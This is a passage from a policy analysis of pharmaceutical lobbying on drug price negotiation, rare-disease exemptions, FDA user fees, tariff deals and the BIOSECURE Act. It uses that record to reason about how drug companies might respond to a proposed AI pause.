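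The cost falls on a small number of very profitable drugs. Eliquis, a blood thinner that Bristol Myers Squibb sells with Pfizer, brought in $13.3 billion worldwide in 2024, and its negotiated Medicare price is 56% lower. AstraZeneca had to accept a 68% cut on its diabetes drug Farxiga. Bristol Myers Squibb and AstraZeneca also increased their lobbying the most among the 17 companies, by 84% and more than 55% respectively. This is consistent with companies lobbying in proportion to what they stand to lose, though both were also negotiating with the White House over other price cuts that year.

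PhRMA lobbied against the law, then sued in 2023 alongside a cancer patients' group and an association of infusion clinics. The US Chamber of Commerce brought its own case. By the end of 2025, no court had struck the programme down. The industry may still have won concessions before the law passed, because an earlier House bill would have covered up to 250 drugs a year and extended the lower prices to private insurers. Three companies, including AbbVie and AstraZeneca, left PhRMA after the law passed, although AstraZeneca has since rejoined.

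PhRMA sued again in October 2026 over a much smaller threat, a new Medicare program called GLOBE. The program uses prices in 19 other countries to calculate rebates that companies must pay on drugs given by doctors. PhRMA argues that the government exceeded its authority and Congress has repeatedly declined to pass such price controls, according to Law360's *PhRMA Sues To Block Medicare Foreign Drug Price Rule*. Officials first expected GLOBE to save $11.9 billion but now expect only $440 million, partly because many of the largest companies have signed deals that protect them from it.

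PhRMA spent money and risked goodwill on a lawsuit over the GLOBE rebate scheme, though only 4% of the original sum was at stake. The pharmaphorum article *PhRMA sues Trump administration over GLOBE rebate scheme* (2026) suggests that PhRMA fears GLOBE could become a model for other price controls. Drug companies might fear a similar precedent in an AI bill.

### Widening the rare-disease exemption

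The 2022 law exempted a drug from negotiation if its only approved use was for one rare disease, so a company that won approval for a second rare disease could lose the exemption. The ORPHAN Cures Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 as part of a budget bill, extended the exemption to drugs approved for several rare diseases. It also delayed negotiation for drugs first approved for a rare disease and later for a common one.

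In *Hundreds of Lobbyists Hired to Undermine Drug Price Negotiations*, Whiteman counted the lobbyists who worked on this bill and two others that would delay negotiation for more drugs. The article comes from Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes all three bills, but the counts come from official disclosures. Organisations hired lobbyists 545 times in the first nine months of 2025, counting each lobbyist-client pair once. Supporters of the bills made 501 of these hires. Novartis had 68 lobbyists on the bills and PhRMA had 61.

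Patient groups joined the campaign too. Patients Rising Now, whose members include PhRMA and several large drug companies, lobbied for the exemption. The Save Rare Treatments Task Force was created specifically to widen it. A consulting firm runs the task force, and its members include BIO. The groups' argument is plausible despite their industry ties, because a company might avoid testing a drug for a second rare disease if success would lower the drug's price.

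The budget law's change to drug price negotiation was worth more than $8 billion to drug companies, Whiteman reports, citing the Congressional Budget Office. Much of the benefit went to a few companies. A Senate Finance Committee report criticizes the law for exempting or delaying negotiation for three of the world's top-selling cancer drugs.

The industry has had less success with a broader request, the EPIC Act, which would give pills the same 13 years as biologics. Whiteman estimates that this change would be worth tens of billions of dollars. President Trump endorsed the idea in April 2025, and 13 of the 17 companies lobbied on the House version, but PhRMA was still lobbying for it in early 2026. A narrow exemption was easier to win because it cost the government less and its supporters could point to patients with rare diseases.

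Winning the exemption didn't make the industry support the rest of the law. In *The IRA's drug pricing program isn't delivering for patients* (December 2026), PhRMA was still attacking the law 17 months after Congress widened the exemption. This counts against the idea that drug companies would back an AI pause in return for an exemption.

### Paying fees for faster reviews

In the late 1980s, the FDA often took more than two years to review a new drug, partly because it had too few reviewers. Drug companies had long opposed paying review fees, fearing that the government would use the money to replace tax funding and that reviews would stay slow. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed both concerns. The fees had to add to the FDA's existing budget, and the FDA committed to reviewing 90% of ordinary applications within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six months by 1997.

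Every company that applied for approval had to pay a fee, so the cost was spread widely, and it was small compared with the benefit. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year. If a successful drug earns $50 million in profit a month, that is about three days of profit. The FDA was an ally because it wanted the staff the fees would fund, and AIDS activists had also been demanding quicker access to new medicines.

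Reviews became much faster. Congress has renewed the law every five years since, and the industry negotiates the terms with the FDA each time. The current version expires in September 2027, and PhRMA's early 2026 disclosure lists "User fee issues". Critics object that the FDA now depends on money from the companies it regulates.

The industry has supported this arrangement for more than 30 years because it keeps getting something in return. An AI regulator could offer a similar bargain. A drug company might accept a licence for advanced biology models if a fee paid for enough inspectors and the regulator had to answer within 60 days. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is open-ended, so it would not give companies that certainty.

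### Separate deals with the White House

In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to seek "most-favoured-nation" prices, which would bring American drug prices down to those in other rich countries. PhRMA publicly called the policy a bad deal. Yet the largest companies began signing their own agreements that September. The first was Pfizer, whose chief executive, Albert Bourla, had become chair of PhRMA's board in February. By January 2026, 16 of the 17 companies the government had approached had signed. NOTUS reported then that the last, Regeneron, was still negotiating, and it signed in April.

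The companies agreed to lower some prices and sell certain medicines through a government website, TrumpRx. Several promised to invest in American factories. In return, the companies got years of relief from new tariffs, including a 100% tariff on imported patented drugs that Trump announced in April 2026. Lilly and Novo also got Medicare and Medicaid to cover their weight-loss drugs. Public Citizen (2026), which obtained the Pfizer and Lilly agreements under freedom-of-information law, argues that the deals favour the companies over patients.

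Once a few companies had tariff relief, the rest risked paying tariffs that their competitors avoided. A united refusal might have been better for the industry, but each company had good reason to settle. The same could happen if a government restricted general agents. Bristol Myers Squibb might seek permission to keep using Claude without waiting for PhRMA to win an exemption for everyone, especially if the law already allowed exceptions for vetted users.

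The deals also reflect a reluctance to confront Trump in public. In February 2025, while his administration was cutting jobs at the FDA, PhRMA held a three-hour public meeting with almost no discussion of the disruption and declined to comment formally on the cuts, according to Citeline's *PhRMA Still All In For Trump Despite Chaos Hitting US Health Sector*. Ubl, then PhRMA's chief executive, praised Trump as a disruptor. The group hoped the new administration would weaken Medicare price negotiation.

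PhRMA's GLOBE lawsuit shows that the industry's reluctance to oppose the White House has limits, though an association can sue the government more easily than a single company that wants tariff relief. That reluctance currently favours staying silent on an AI pause or opposing it, since Trump himself rejects outside control of AI. PhRMA also tends to fit its arguments to his priorities. It has warned that price controls would help China overtake the United States in medicine, according to Pink Sheet's *PhRMA Kicks Off Year Attacking China, Wrapping Agenda In American Flag*, and it could easily make the same argument against an American AI pause. If a president supported a pause, drug companies might be much slower to criticise it.

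### When lobbying is worth the cost

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. Anyone in a large group can let others do the work and still share the benefit. A price cut on Eliquis matters a great deal to the two companies that sell it, while each taxpayer gains only a few dollars, so the companies hire more lobbyists than the taxpayers do.

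For a drug company, lobbying against a bill is worth roughly what the company would lose if the bill passed, multiplied by how much the lobbying reduces the chance that it passes. Suppose a $5 million campaign would make an AI pause one percentage point less likely. The table uses illustrative losses of $130 million from a two-year halt to training and $625 million if the law also banned agents.

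| Kind of pause | Value of the campaign to one company | Value to twenty similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to training | $1.3 million | $26 million |
| Agents banned as well | $6.3 million | $125 million |

No single company would pay for the whole campaign to prevent a halt to training, even though the twenty companies together would gain five times what it cost. PhRMA exists partly to solve this problem by splitting such costs among its members. But banks, law firms and software companies would also lose from a pause, so PhRMA could leave the lobbying to them. The US Chamber of Commerce already had 91 lobbyists working on AI issues in 2025, more than any other organisation that Tanglis and O'Grady counted.

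The low chance of a pause also makes lobbying less worthwhile. If a halt to training has a 2% chance of becoming law, the company's expected loss is $2.6 million, so a $5 million campaign would not be worth funding even if it were certain to defeat the bill. At a 20% chance, the expected loss would be $26 million. An industry that seems indifferent today could start lobbying quickly once a bill has a real chance of passing.

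If a badly worded ban on weapons-related AI covered toxicity models, drug companies would be among the main losers, and they couldn't count on banks to defend them. They would probably campaign to narrow the wording, as they did for rare-disease drugs, and patient groups would probably help. Once lawmakers had exempted these models, the remaining loss would be smaller and shared with many other industries, so drug companies would have little reason to keep lobbying.

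The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep out competitors or weaken makers of substitutes. A company might want a pause for the same reason. PhRMA already asks for tougher rules on other industries, including more oversight of insurers and limits on how pharmacy benefit managers earn money. It complains that half of spending on brand-name medicines goes to organisations that didn't make them.

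So supporting limits on another industry would not be out of character for drug companies. But hospitals and middlemen take a share of drug revenue now, while AI developers don't yet sell any medicines. A company such as GSK, which regards Anthropic as a competitor, might be more inclined to support limits on AI developers if Anthropic had a drug close to approval.

### A rule that falls on suppliers

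The industry's response to price controls is an imperfect guide to how it would respond to an AI pause. Price controls reduce what companies earn from medicines they already sell, so Bristol Myers Squibb can work out fairly precisely what a 56% price cut costs it. A pause would affect AI developers first, and a drug company would have to guess how much an unreleased model might have helped it.

AI developers that opposed a pause would lead the lobbying, and they might recruit drug companies as allies much as drug companies recruit patient groups. A drug company could join a debate it would otherwise have ignored if an important supplier asked it to testify. PhRMA would also be dealing with officials it knows less well. In early 2026, it reported lobbying Congress, the health department, Medicare's administrators and the patent office, but not the Commerce Department, where the main frontier-AI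 bills would put a new regulator. Anthropic's lobbyists have already met Commerce officials.

The BIOSECURE Act may be a closer comparison. It restricts federal money for organisations that use certain Chinese biotech suppliers, some of which do research and manufacturing for American drug companies. BIO at first opposed the bill, then switched to supporting it in March 2024, when Congress was treating the suppliers as a threat to national security. In a BIO survey, members said they might need up to eight years to change suppliers. The House then passed a version that let existing contracts run until 2032, and Congress enacted a later version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence law.

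BIO accepted a restriction on its members' suppliers but wanted a long transition. If drug companies came to see an AI pause as a security measure they couldn't stop, they might similarly accept it and ask to keep the models they already use. The comparison is imperfect because a drug company can move its manufacturing from China to Ireland or India, while a pause on all frontier developers would leave it with no other supplier of better models.
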